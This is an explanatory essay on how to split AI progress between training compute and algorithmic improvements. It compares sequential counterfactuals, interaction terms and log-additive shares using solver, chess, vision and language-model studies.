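# Dividing AI Progress Between Compute and Algorithms: Shapley Values, Counterfactuals and Logarithmic Shares

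## Compute, algorithms and the gain that needs both

AI systems have improved since the early 2010s because developers trained them with far more computing power and researchers found ways to get more out of the same amount. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) asked how much each had contributed to language models, which learn to predict text. People usually want the answer as a compute share, the percentage of the total improvement that came from compute. But some of the improvement needed both, so anyone calculating this percentage has to decide how to count that part.

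### The two factors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one operation on numbers with a decimal point. A language model's training compute is approximately six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). A model with one billion parameters and 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI of 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, and 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, from 2023, a roughly 10,000-fold increase in four years.

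The compute count covers the run that produced the model but not the experiments before it. Faster and cheaper chips are compute gains because they let a developer buy more operations without changing how many a model needs.

"Algorithm" has a wider meaning here than in programming. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, apply the word to the design of the network, the rule that adjusts the parameters during training, and the way a developer splits a budget between a bigger model and more text. Algorithmic progress is then any change, including better training data, that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. Anson Ho of Epoch AI prefers "software progress" for this reason, and argued in a 2026 essay that most of it may come from data.

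The wide definition partly reflects how researchers measure algorithmic progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that researchers usually don't observe it directly. They take the growth in capability, subtract what the growth in compute explains, and attribute the rest to algorithms, much as economists estimate productivity. Any error in the compute figures therefore causes an error in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

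The definition is narrow in that it counts only reductions in the number of operations. FlashAttention, a faster way of running one part of a language model on a chip, saves time and energy but does not reduce the number of operations, so it does not count as progress by this measure.

### Loss and scaling laws

The most common measure of a language model's performance is loss. Given a passage, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual next token, averaged over many tokens, so lower is better. A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 10% has a loss of about 2.3, and one that always gives it 50% has a loss of about 0.69. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 10 for the first model and 2 for the second.

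No model can bring the loss down to zero, because text is not fully predictable. For example, "She ordered a cup of" may continue with "tea" or "coffee". The lowest possible loss, or floor, depends on the text, not the model. Gundlach and colleagues estimate it at 1.9 for the web pages they used, and other fits they list, some on different text, range from 1.68 to 2.01. The loss above the floor is called the reducible loss.

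A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts loss from compute, or from model size and amount of data. The short form is

L = E + k / Cᵅ

where L is the loss, E the floor, C the training compute, and k and α constants that researchers fit to a series of training runs. For a modern transformer, the network design behind most current language models, Gundlach and colleagues found an α of 0.093. With that value, ten times the compute removes about 19% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes some 1,700 times the compute. Returns to compute are steady but expensive, which is why a change that does the work of extra compute is worth so much.

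### Two curves and the gap between them

A graph can plot performance against training compute, on a scale where each step to the right multiplies compute by ten. Models that use the old algorithm lie on a rising curve, and models that use a better algorithm lie on another curve above it. The vertical gap between the curves is the performance that the new algorithm adds at a given amount of compute. The horizontal gap represents the factor by which compute must increase for the old algorithm to match the new one's performance, and this factor is the compute-equivalent gain.

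*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures an improvement by how much more compute would have had the same effect. The method starts with a model trained the old way with compute C, then applies the improvement at the same C and records performance before and after. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is the compute the old way would have needed to reach the higher performance. In the paper's toy example, the improved model does as well as an old-style model with five times the compute, so the gain is 5.

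Converting improvements into equivalent increases in compute puts them on a common scale. Otherwise, there is no obvious way to compare ten points of accuracy on a mathematics test with a ten per cent fall in perplexity. The conversion is rough. A gain of 5 on one benchmark does not make a technique as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra compute tends to help with everything, while learning to use a calculator helps mostly with arithmetic.

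Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain. A model trained with 10²² FLOP and an algorithm with a gain of 5 has an effective compute of 5 × 10²² FLOP, meaning it performs as well as a model trained with that much compute and the old algorithm. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that algorithms became three times as efficient every year, which gives a gain of about 80 from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It multiplies this gain by the 10,000-fold growth in training compute to estimate that effective compute grew about 800,000-fold.

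If the old and new curves are parallel, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimates, the gain is the same at every level of compute and the innovation is scale-invariant. If the new curve is steeper, the gap widens as compute grows. The innovation is then scale-dependent, and a single number for the gain means little without the point on the graph where it was measured. Davidson and colleagues measure the gain at the improved model's performance level. Gundlach and colleagues measure it at the old model's level, by finding how much less compute the new algorithm needs to match that model. The two procedures agree on parallel curves but generally not on others. If the old curve flattens out below the new model's performance, the gain can't be measured at that level, because no amount of compute would let the old algorithm reach it.

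### Four corners

Over any period in which both algorithms and compute changed, the old and new algorithms can be paired with the old and new amounts of compute in four ways. Every method of dividing the credit is based on these four combinations. The table gives the error rate for each, which is the percentage of test questions that a hypothetical system gets wrong.

| Algorithms | Compute | Error (invented) | How anyone would know |
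|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 60 | Someone built it |
| Old | New | 40 | Run it, model it or guess |
| New | Old | 50 | Run it, model it or guess |
| New | New | 20 | Someone built it |

The historical record usually includes only the old system and the new one, because nobody had much reason to spend a 2023 budget on a 2012 design. Ho of Epoch AI gives a more recent example. Records of past models can't tell us how GPT-4 would have turned out with ten times the compute and the techniques of its own day. Ho and colleagues list the same problem among the limitations of their study, since algorithms improved as scale grew, which makes their effects hard to separate statistically.

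The best remedy is to test the missing combinations of algorithms and compute. New algorithms are easy to test with old compute budgets, which are small by present standards. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits and cut its error rate by 60% by modernising the training while keeping the network at its original size. They also describe an experiment that tested both mixed combinations for programs that decide whether a logical formula can be made true. Programs from 2019 on 1999-era hardware solved about as many problems as early-2000s programs on 2019 hardware.

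Such an experiment takes much more compute for large language models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired each of seven years' model recipes with each of seven years' text collections and trained a model on every combination. Both factors count as algorithms here, so the grid does not measure the effect of compute, but it gives an idea of what such an experiment involves. The largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the estimate for GPT-2. A simple sum of a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores across the grid. The other 12% combines real interaction with noise, and the two are hard to separate with only one run per cell.

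When nobody can run a particular combination of compute and algorithms, researchers estimate its result with an equation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, fitted one to 809 models, linking the score on a broad knowledge test to training compute, release period and developer. The equation gives a score for any combination of these, including ones that never existed. But its form fixes part of the answer in advance. It expresses the score in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) and adds separate terms for compute and release period, so ten times the compute adds the same amount to the log-odds in every period.

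Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, the type of network that transformers replaced, with up to about 20 million parameters. They then extended the fitted line to the compute budgets of 2023, several orders of magnitude beyond their runs. The extrapolation may be right, but it is closer to a guess, because no one has trained an LSTM at that scale to check it.

The observed corners are also somewhat uncertain, because companies often do not publish their training compute. The figure for GPT-4, for example, is an outside estimate.

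### The gain that needs both

In the invented example, error falls from 60 to 20, so the total gain is 40 points. New compute alone brings error down to 40, a gain of 20. New algorithms alone bring it down to 50, a gain of 10. The separate gains add up to 30, and 10 points are left over. This remainder is the interaction:

interaction = total gain − gain from compute alone − gain from algorithms alone

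10 = 40 − 20 − 10

In terms of the four corners, with P(algorithms, compute) for performance, where higher is better:

interaction = P(new, new) − P(old, new) − P(new, old) + P(old, old)

For a measure such as error, where lower is better, all four signs flip.

New compute and new algorithms are each worth the same 10 extra points when the other is already in place. New compute is worth 20 points with the old algorithms and 30 with the new ones, which it takes from 50 to 20. New algorithms are worth 10 points with the old compute and 20 with the new.

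Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to reason step by step before it answers, typically helps bigger models more, as Davidson and colleagues note. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of this interaction between compute and algorithms, in which capability equals min(A, T) × T. A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If both start at 10, capability is 100. Raising only compute to 100 gives 10 × 100 = 1,000. Raising only algorithm quality to 100 gives 10 × 10 = 100, which is no gain, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. Raising both to 100 gives 100 × 100 = 10,000. Of the total gain of 9,900, compute alone accounts for 900, algorithms alone account for none, and the interaction accounts for 9,000.

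The interaction can also be zero, when each factor adds the same amount regardless of the other, or negative, when the gains overlap. If compute alone and algorithms alone would each cut the error rate from 60% to 20%, the two together cannot cut it by 80 points, because the error rate can't fall below zero.

### Who gets the 10?

People who ask what share of AI progress is due to compute mostly want to make a decision or a forecast. Training compute has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, according to figures cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and shortages of power or capital could slow that growth. Mertens and colleagues ask whether better algorithms could sustain the past rate of progress if it does slow, and whether countries with less compute can catch up with the leaders.

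Compute policy also depends on how much of the algorithmic gain requires large training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) discusses a proposed international agreement to cap training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The proposal assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If so, after four years a run at the cap could achieve what once took about 80 times as much compute, and the cap would keep limiting capabilities only if governments also restricted research on algorithms. If much of the algorithmic gain appears only in very large runs, the cap alone limits capabilities more effectively, and the case for restricting research is weaker.

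The invented example shows why the leftover points matter for such questions. If compute had stayed at its old level, the improvement would have been only 10 points instead of 40, a loss of 30. If algorithms had stayed at their old level, it would have been 20 points, a loss of 20. The two losses add up to 50 points, more than the whole improvement, because both include the 10 points that require compute and algorithms together. The shares for compute and algorithms must add up to 100%, so they can count those 10 points only once.

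Compute alone accounts for 20 points of the gain and algorithms alone for 10. The remaining 10 points require both. Changing one factor at a time credits these points to whichever factor changes second. Adding logarithms measures progress in a unit meant to eliminate them. The Shapley value averages over the possible orders, which splits them equally between the two factors.

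## Sequential counterfactuals: old algorithms with new compute, and the reverse

The simplest way to divide an improvement is to change one factor at a time and credit each with the gain at its own step. This is called a sequential counterfactual because the factors change in a chosen order and the system with only one factor changed usually never existed.

### Why the order matters

In the invented example, where error falls from 60 to 20, the two possible orders divide the 40 points like this:

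| Order | Credit to compute | Credit to algorithms | Compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute first | 60 to 40: 20 points | 40 to 20: 20 points | 50% |
| Algorithms first | 50 to 20: 30 points | 60 to 50: 10 points | 75% |

Both rows use the same four error rates. Compute's share rises from 50% to 75% only because compute moves from first place to last.

Its credit differs between the rows by 10 points, which is exactly the interaction. This holds for any numbers. With performance again written as P(algorithms, compute), the credit to compute is

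P(old, new) − P(old, old) if compute changes first

P(new, new) − P(new, old) if compute changes last

Subtracting the upper line from the lower one gives

P(new, new) − P(new, old) − P(old, new) + P(old, old)

which is the definition of the interaction. The same subtraction works for algorithms. The factor that changes first therefore gets only the gain it would have produced alone, while the factor that changes last gets its solo gain plus the whole interaction. If the interaction is negative, the last factor gets less than its solo gain, and if it is zero, the order makes no difference.

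Compute's share of the credit can vary widely with the order of the changes. In the example from Cunningham and colleagues where capability equals min(A, T) × T, compute gets 9% of the credit if it changes first and 100% if it changes last. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) treats training data as a third factor and averages over all six possible orders.

Either order is reasonable. Changing compute first shows how much the old methods would have gained from more compute. Changing it last shows how much of the new performance would disappear if compute went back to its old level. Reporting either result as "the" compute share can mislead readers if the order isn't stated.

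### Logic solvers from two decades

Older branches of computing are good for testing the missing combinations because the programs are small and some of the old machines still work. In these studies, more compute means faster hardware.

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran the experiment that Ho and colleagues describe, testing programs called SAT solvers on 200 logical formulas. The old machine was a 1999 Pentium III running at 467 MHz, and the new one was a 2019 server. The old solvers were Grasp (1996), zChaff (2001) and siege (2003), and the new ones were Glucose (2016), CaDiCal (2019) and MapleSat19 (2019). Each solver had 15 minutes and 512 megabytes of memory per formula.

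Fichte and colleagues published the number of formulas solved for each of the four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware, which is enough to calculate the hardware share in both orders. In the table, "Combined" counts a formula as solved if any of the three solvers in the group solved it.

| Solvers compared | Old solver, old machine | Old solver, new machine | New solver, old machine | New solver, new machine | Hardware share if first | Hardware share if last |
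|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three old and three new, combined | 87 | 124 | 124 | 198 | 33% | 67% |
| Three old and three new, averaged | 53 | 80 | 94 | 191 | 20% | 70% |
| siege and Glucose | 37 | 93 | 106 | 188 | 37% | 54% |
| Grasp and MapleSat19 | 73 | 76 | 77 | 195 | 2% | 97% |

In the top row, hardware alone added 37 formulas, algorithms alone added 37, and another 37 needed both. This interaction is larger in the bottom row. Twenty years of hardware progress helped Grasp solve only three more formulas, and MapleSat19 solved only four more than Grasp on the old machine. Together, the new solver and the new machine added 122, 115 of which needed both.

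Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That conclusion doesn't depend on which factor is changed first, because it compares new algorithms on old hardware with old algorithms on new hardware, and neither combination includes the interaction between the two factors. But the comparison only ranks the factors by what each did alone, and doesn't give either a share of the total.

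The choice of formulas also affected the result. The researchers rejected one older set because it was too easy for modern solvers, and avoided some recent competition problems because they were too big for the old machine. On the set they chose, the new solvers on the new machine solved 198 of the 200 formulas between them, so they had almost no room to improve. A harder set might have shown a larger interaction.

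### Solvers for planning problems

Linear programming finds the best values for a set of quantities under constraints, such as the cheapest way to ship goods from several warehouses. In mixed-integer programming, some of the quantities must be whole numbers, which usually makes the problem much harder. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measured progress in solvers for both.

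To isolate the effect of hardware, they ran an old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop. The modern machine was about 20 times as fast on average, although the factor varied from 16 to 47 across one set of 33 problems. To isolate the effect of algorithms, they ran old and new solvers on the modern machine, taking the fastest solver of each generation for each problem. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed-integer ones. Multiplying by the hardware factor gives total speed-ups of about 180 and 1,000.

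Erdil and Besiroglu describe the study as also running new solvers on old hardware. However, Koch and colleagues state that the new programs wouldn't run on the old 32-bit machines, so the study lacks one of the four combinations of old and new solvers and hardware. They therefore measure the gains in only one order, hardware first and then algorithms.

This order favours algorithms in at least one respect. The modern machine had eight processor cores. Old programs get almost no benefit from extra cores until somebody redesigns them, but the new solvers could use all eight. The resulting speed-up needs both the cores and the redesigned software, but all of it counts as algorithmic because algorithms changed last.

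Better algorithms can also make extra hardware less useful. Mixed-integer solvers search a branching tree of possibilities. Most of the new algorithms shrink the tree, while extra cores let a solver examine more branches at the same time, so the extra cores help less when the tree is smaller. Koch and colleagues write that hardware and algorithms are for this reason no longer as complementary as they once were.

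The order matters even more if the unit is seconds saved. Suppose a problem took 1,000 seconds in 2001 and takes one second now, with a 20-fold gain from hardware and an independent 50-fold gain from algorithms. Hardware gets 95% of the credit if it changes first, cutting the time from 1,000 seconds to 50, but only 2% if it changes last, cutting the time from 20 seconds to one. The interaction is −931 seconds, because either factor alone would save most of the same seconds. Multiplying speed-up factors, as Koch and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

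### Chess engines

Chess has a long record of both programs and machines, and a standard measure of playing strength, the Elo rating. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one will win. Even with this record, estimates of how much hardware contributed to progress disagree. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Tom Adamczewski held processor speed fixed in a 2022 study and found that hardware had contributed about twice as much as software. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) quotes an earlier review in which Katja Grace attributed roughly half of the progress to hardware, based on very noisy estimates.

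Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, tested version 3 of the Stockfish engine, from 2013, and version 13, from 2021. A good desktop processor from 2021 ran Stockfish about eight times as fast as one from 2013. With eight times the compute, the old version gained 189 Elo points. On an independent rating list, the two versions were 379 points apart, so Hippke concluded that compute explained about half of the progress. The Stockfish team's own tests, which pit new versions against old ones, gave a gap of 631 points, which reduces compute's share to 30%.

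I think these percentages are too high as compute shares.

The rating list compares both versions on the same hardware, so the 379 points are the gain from software alone. If there was no interaction, the total gain was 189 + 379 = 568 points, and compute's share was a third. Hippke didn't report a rating for the new version with eight times the compute, so the size of the interaction is unknown. Hippke also found that the old version needed about 32 times the compute to match the new one, while hardware had supplied only eight times, which also suggests that software was the larger factor.

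Part of the disagreement probably comes from the studies covering different periods. Hippke ran the Stockfish tests after Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered a prize for such experiments in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). In the discussion there, Hippke estimated that doubling compute adds about 300 points when an engine has very little of it, but only about 30 after ten doublings. A study that starts with slow machines will therefore tend to find a bigger contribution from hardware than one that starts in 2013.

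### A digit reader from 1989

Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of the 1989 digit-reading network is one of the few neural network experiments to test all four combinations of old and new training methods with smaller and larger amounts of training data. The larger dataset also took more compute to process. The rebuilt network misread 4.09% of the test digits. Modern training methods alone cut this to 1.59%, while using about seven times as many training images with the old methods cut it to 2.74%. Both changes together cut it to 1.25%.

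The interaction here is negative. The methods alone reduced error by 2.50 percentage points and the data alone by 1.35, but together they reduced it by only 2.84. Extra data gets 48% of the credit if it changes first and 12% if it changes last. In the SAT results, by contrast, moving hardware to last place raised its share. One likely reason for the negative interaction is that both changes corrected some of the same mistakes, since several of the modern methods work by stopping a network from memorising a small set of examples.

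Even this experiment didn't hold compute quite fixed. The modern methods needed 80 passes through the training images instead of 23, which almost quadrupled the training time. Some of the gain from "methods alone" therefore depended on extra compute.

### Matching AlexNet

Another version of the method fixes the performance and measures the compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used AlexNet, a 2012 network that labels photographs, as their standard. They reimplemented 15 popular later models with few adjustments and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The most efficient model needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. Over the period they studied, the compute required halved about every 16 months.

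This approach is practical because AlexNet's accuracy is already on record and later models need little compute to match it, so nobody has to guess how AlexNet would perform with a modern amount of compute. But it measures only how much the compute needed for a 2012 result fell, not how much compute the 2012 algorithm would have needed to reach the accuracy of later models.

The choice of threshold can greatly change the answer. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the halving time at five levels of accuracy. The right-hand column converts each halving time into a yearly rate.

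| Accuracy required | Halving time in months | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 | 2.9-fold |
| 70% | 7.46 | 3.0-fold |
| 80% | 6.71 | 3.5-fold |
| 84% | 5.35 | 4.7-fold |
| 88% | 0.67 | about 250,000-fold |

AlexNet's accuracy on this measure was about 63%. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time falls by less than a third, so the choice of threshold matters only moderately in that range. Nearly all of the change comes between 84% and 88%. A 250,000-fold improvement every year is not believable, which suggests that the measure becomes unreliable when the threshold is close to the limit of what the older algorithms could do.

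The equation that Erdil and Besiroglu fitted to their data shows how this can happen. It predicts accuracy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1, one that rises with compute and one that rises with data. Even with unlimited compute, accuracy can't exceed the number for data. With their central estimates, that limit is about 0.86 for a 2012 algorithm trained on AlexNet's 1.28 million images, so the algorithm could reach 84% with an enormous amount of compute but could never reach 88%.

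The threshold doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the two studies. At 60%, slightly below AlexNet's level, Erdil and Besiroglu still get a halving time of under eight months, about half of Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest that reimplementing old models with modern software libraries may also have hidden some of the progress, because the old models then benefit from later improvements.

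### When the old algorithm never gets there

Sometimes no amount of compute would let the old algorithm match the new one. In practice, the gain is just as hard to measure when the amount needed is too large for anyone to test.

Koch and colleagues had this problem with mixed-integer programs. In a standard collection of 240 problems, 149 were too hard for any of the old solvers to solve within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers took a geometric mean of 104 seconds. We don't know how long the old solvers would have needed, so we can't calculate the speed-up.

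Researchers can estimate a speed-up by treating each problem the old solver failed to solve as if it had finished at the time limit, but the result then depends mostly on the limit. Koch and colleagues show that a one-hour limit gives a speed-up of 37 and a 24-hour limit gives 335. Some comparisons also multiply the time for each unsolved problem by a penalty. With a 24-hour limit and a penalty factor of 100, the calculated speed-up becomes 8,125. Koch and colleagues preferred to report a 50-fold speed-up on the problems that both generations could solve, and to report separately the large group of problems that only the new solvers could solve.

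Extra time would probably not have helped the old solvers much. Only 14 problems took them between two and 24 hours, so a twelve-fold increase in time brought few new solutions. Given enough memory and time, however, the old solvers solved every linear program in the test set that the new ones could.

Hippke had Rebel 6, a 1990s chess engine, play 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish on a modern machine, and Rebel lost every game. Elo ratings depend on how often the weaker player wins or draws, so the match showed that the gap was large but not how large.

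These failures don't affect every sequential counterfactual. If the unit is performance at a fixed amount of compute, the old algorithm always has a score, such as the number of problems solved in a day or an error rate. Fichte and colleagues could fill all four corners because they counted solved formulas. But with this method, a problem counts as unsolved whether the old solver would have finished it in 16 minutes or never.

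### When the new algorithm is worse on a small computer

The new algorithm can also do worse than the old one at the old level of compute. Suppose one program takes N² steps to process N items and another takes 1,000 × N. The second is much faster for a million items, but for 100 items it takes 100,000 steps and the first takes only 10,000. The first is therefore better for someone whose computer can only handle small inputs.

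Erdil and Besiroglu cite a real example from Karpathy's digit reader. A miniature vision transformer, a newer type of image network, performed worse than the 1989 design when both used the same amount of compute. Ho and colleagues likewise warn that, among language models, LSTMs can be more efficient than transformers at small scale.

In such cases the sequential method gives strange shares. Suppose that in the invented example the new algorithms with old compute had an error of 65 instead of 50, worse than the original 60. If algorithms change first, they get −5 points, or −12.5% of the improvement, and compute gets 112.5%. If compute changes first, each gets 50%. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, but a share above 100% is hard to use. It means only that the new algorithms did worse than the old ones until compute was increased.

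Christiano explains this by dividing progress in chess into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. The third part is a form of interaction, because it is worth little without the bigger machines. To measure it, Christiano proposes two matches. The first measures the least compute the new engine needs to beat the old engine running on its original hardware. The second measures how much compute the old engine needs to beat the new engine running on modern hardware.

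In Christiano's illustration, the new engine might win the match at the old level with 1% of the old compute, a 100-fold gain. At the new level, the old engine might need 10,000 times the modern compute. The 100-fold gain reflects software that is better even on a small machine, while the 10,000-fold gain also includes adaptation to big machines, which would account for the remaining factor of 100. A forecaster estimating what more research could achieve without more hardware needs the 100-fold figure.

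In the SAT results, MapleSat19 may be an example of such adaptation. It won the 2019 competition for SAT solvers, but on the 1999 machine it solved fewer formulas than either of the other two new solvers. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation, but suspected that the solver's developers had tuned it heavily for modern hardware.

An algorithm's credit can be negative if "new algorithms" means one particular modern program, but not if it means everything that researchers now know, because a modern researcher with an old computer could always use the old program. Christiano chose the broader meaning and suggested testing old hardware with whichever modern engine works best on a very small computer. Even this test may underestimate what modern knowledge could do on old hardware, since few people still write chess engines for computers from the 1990s.

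## Adding logarithms: shares of effective compute

In the planning example, solving time fell from 1,000 seconds to one, and hardware's share of the seconds saved was 95% or 2%, depending on which improvement was counted first. But the 20-fold speed-up from hardware and the 50-fold speed-up from algorithms multiply to 1,000 in either order. The log-additive decomposition takes the logarithms of these speed-ups, which turns their product into a sum that is easy to divide into shares.

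### From a product to a sum

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor a and training compute by a factor c, effective compute grows by a × c. Taking logarithms gives

log(a × c) = log a + log c

and each factor's share is its own logarithm divided by the total:

compute share = log c / (log a + log c)

For the solvers, hardware's share is log 20 / log 1,000, or 43%, in either order. The base doesn't matter, because changing it multiplies both logarithms by the same number. In base 2, the logarithms count doublings of speed, 4.3 from hardware and 5.6 from algorithms. Every doubling counts equally, even though the first saves 500 seconds and the last saves about one.

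If compute doubles every T months and efficiency doubles every S months, the compute share is S / (S + T). The length of the period cancels out.

The formula also works with more than two factors, and Epoch AI used it to split the growth of training compute into three. Each year, the number of chips in large training runs grew 1.69-fold, the length of the runs 1.53-fold and the speed of the chips 1.41-fold. By the formula, about 40% of the growth came from more chips, 33% from longer runs and 27% from faster chips. These factors can be multiplied because the number of operations is chips times speed times time, apart from small changes in how fully the runs use their chips, whereas it is an assumption that algorithms and compute multiply.

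### From 2014 to 2023

The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Ho and colleagues. Using a statistical model fitted to past language models, they estimated that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 improved performance as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. They put the growth in training compute at about a million-fold, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. In powers of ten, that is 6 from compute and 4.34 from algorithms:

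compute share = 6 / (6 + 4.34) = 58%

The paper describes compute's part as "slightly under two-thirds", but 58% is closer to three-fifths.

The million-fold figure for compute growth is also an overestimate. It assumes that compute doubles about every six months, but nine years at that rate is 18 doublings, or about 262,000-fold growth. With this figure, compute's share falls to 56%. An almost fourfold error in compute growth changes the share by less than three percentage points because the logarithm compresses it.

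Uncertainty about the rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. In Ho and colleagues' preferred model, efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. If compute doubles every six months, the compute share is again 58%, but the interval runs from 43% to 70%. Even if the model is right, the data are not precise enough to show which factor contributed more.

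Ho and colleagues call the extrapolation naive and caution mainly that their data contain no 22,000-fold gain, or even a 10,000-fold one. The figure comes from extending an estimated rate over nine years. Observing such a gain directly would require a recent model that matches an old one's performance with 1/22,000 of the compute. Few such pairs could exist, because early researchers are unlikely to have trained language models with very large amounts of compute.

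They also warn that some techniques may stop helping as models grow, and that recent ones may do little for small models. They therefore found no compelling evidence that combining all the modern techniques could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

### When the order makes no difference

The split is free of order if performance depends on algorithms and compute only through their product. With A for algorithmic efficiency and C for training compute, the condition is

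performance = F(A × C)

where F is any function that rises with effective compute. Doubling A must then do exactly what doubling C does, however large either already is. In other words, every algorithmic gain must be scale-invariant.

If the condition holds, the estimates from Ho and colleagues fill all four corners:

| Algorithms | Compute | Effective compute (2014 = 1) | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
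| 2014 | 2014 | 1 | 0 |
| 2014 | 2023 | 1 million | 6 |
| 2023 | 2014 | 22,000 | 4.34 |
| 2023 | 2023 | 22 billion | 10.34 |

In the last column, compute adds 6 whether it changes first or last, and the interaction is 10.34 − 6 − 4.34 + 0 = 0. The same happens with any numbers. Using subscripts 0 for old and 1 for new, the interaction is

(log A₁ + log C₁) − (log A₀ + log C₁) − (log A₁ + log C₀) + (log A₀ + log C₀) = 0

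because every term appears once with a plus and once with a minus.

The logarithm is essential because, in the column for effective compute itself, the interaction makes up more than 99.99% of the total gain. Compute would get almost none of the credit if it changed first and almost all of it if it changed last.

The zero interaction follows from assuming that gains are scale-invariant and measuring the outcome in log effective compute, so it is not a finding about AI. If an algorithm's gain instead rises from 10-fold at the old level of compute to 100-fold at the new one, the interaction is log 100 − log 10, or one power of ten, and the order matters again.

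Distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, breaks the condition in another way. Anson Ho of Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, an apparent gain of more than 30 times. But a developer who used as much compute to distill BERT as was used to train it couldn't expect a model worth 30 times that compute, because distillation reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities without giving access to higher ones.

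### The condition as an equation

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds the condition into its model of progress. It combines results from 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each AI model and assumes that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the amount of capability that extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. Progress raises b without changing k, so the old and new lines are parallel. The researchers point out that real progress could also change k, but they didn't have enough data to test this in detail.

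In this model, capability rises in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute, so the shares can be calculated directly from capability scores. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms alone would have added about 0.30. The remaining 0.25 is attributed to compute, a share of about 46% using unrounded figures. Those 0.25 units correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to direct estimates. This is a useful check, but a rough one, because the two capability rates come from partly different sets of models.

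The weak point is the estimate of k, which comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. With a lower k, compute accounts for less of the improvement and algorithms for more.

| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from algorithms | Implied compute share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 units | 45% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 units | 53% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 units | 27% |

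The researchers were more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result, but had no strong reason to leave it out.

Mertens and colleagues make the same kind of assumption with log-odds. In their equation, ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds of a correct answer. Moving from their earliest release period, which ended in autumn 2023, to their latest, which ended in early 2025, adds 0.69. This is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10 to the power of 0.69/0.79, or about 7.5. They found no statistically significant difference in the effect of compute between periods, which gives the condition some support, although only over about two and a half years.

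### Which models to compare

The best model in the earliest period of that dataset was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the latest was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Training compute grew about 5,000-fold between them, while shared algorithmic progress contributed a 7.5-fold gain. Compute's share is therefore 81%, compared with 58% for 2014 to 2023.

The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. GPT-4 came out in the same early period as Llama 2 70B and used roughly 26 times as much compute. At the other end, the dataset uses an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, while Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶, as the largest known training run. If the comparison started from GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, compute would have grown about 24-fold and its share would fall to roughly 61%. However, when Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis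 without the outside estimates, compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier.

Even with logarithms, a share can exceed 100%. The full equation also has terms for the developer and the individual model. With these included, compute added 2.9 to the log-odds between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, but the total rise was only 2.5, so compute's share is about 116%. It exceeds 100% because GPT-4.5 used compute less efficiently, relative to OpenAI's other models, than Llama 2 70B did relative to Meta's.

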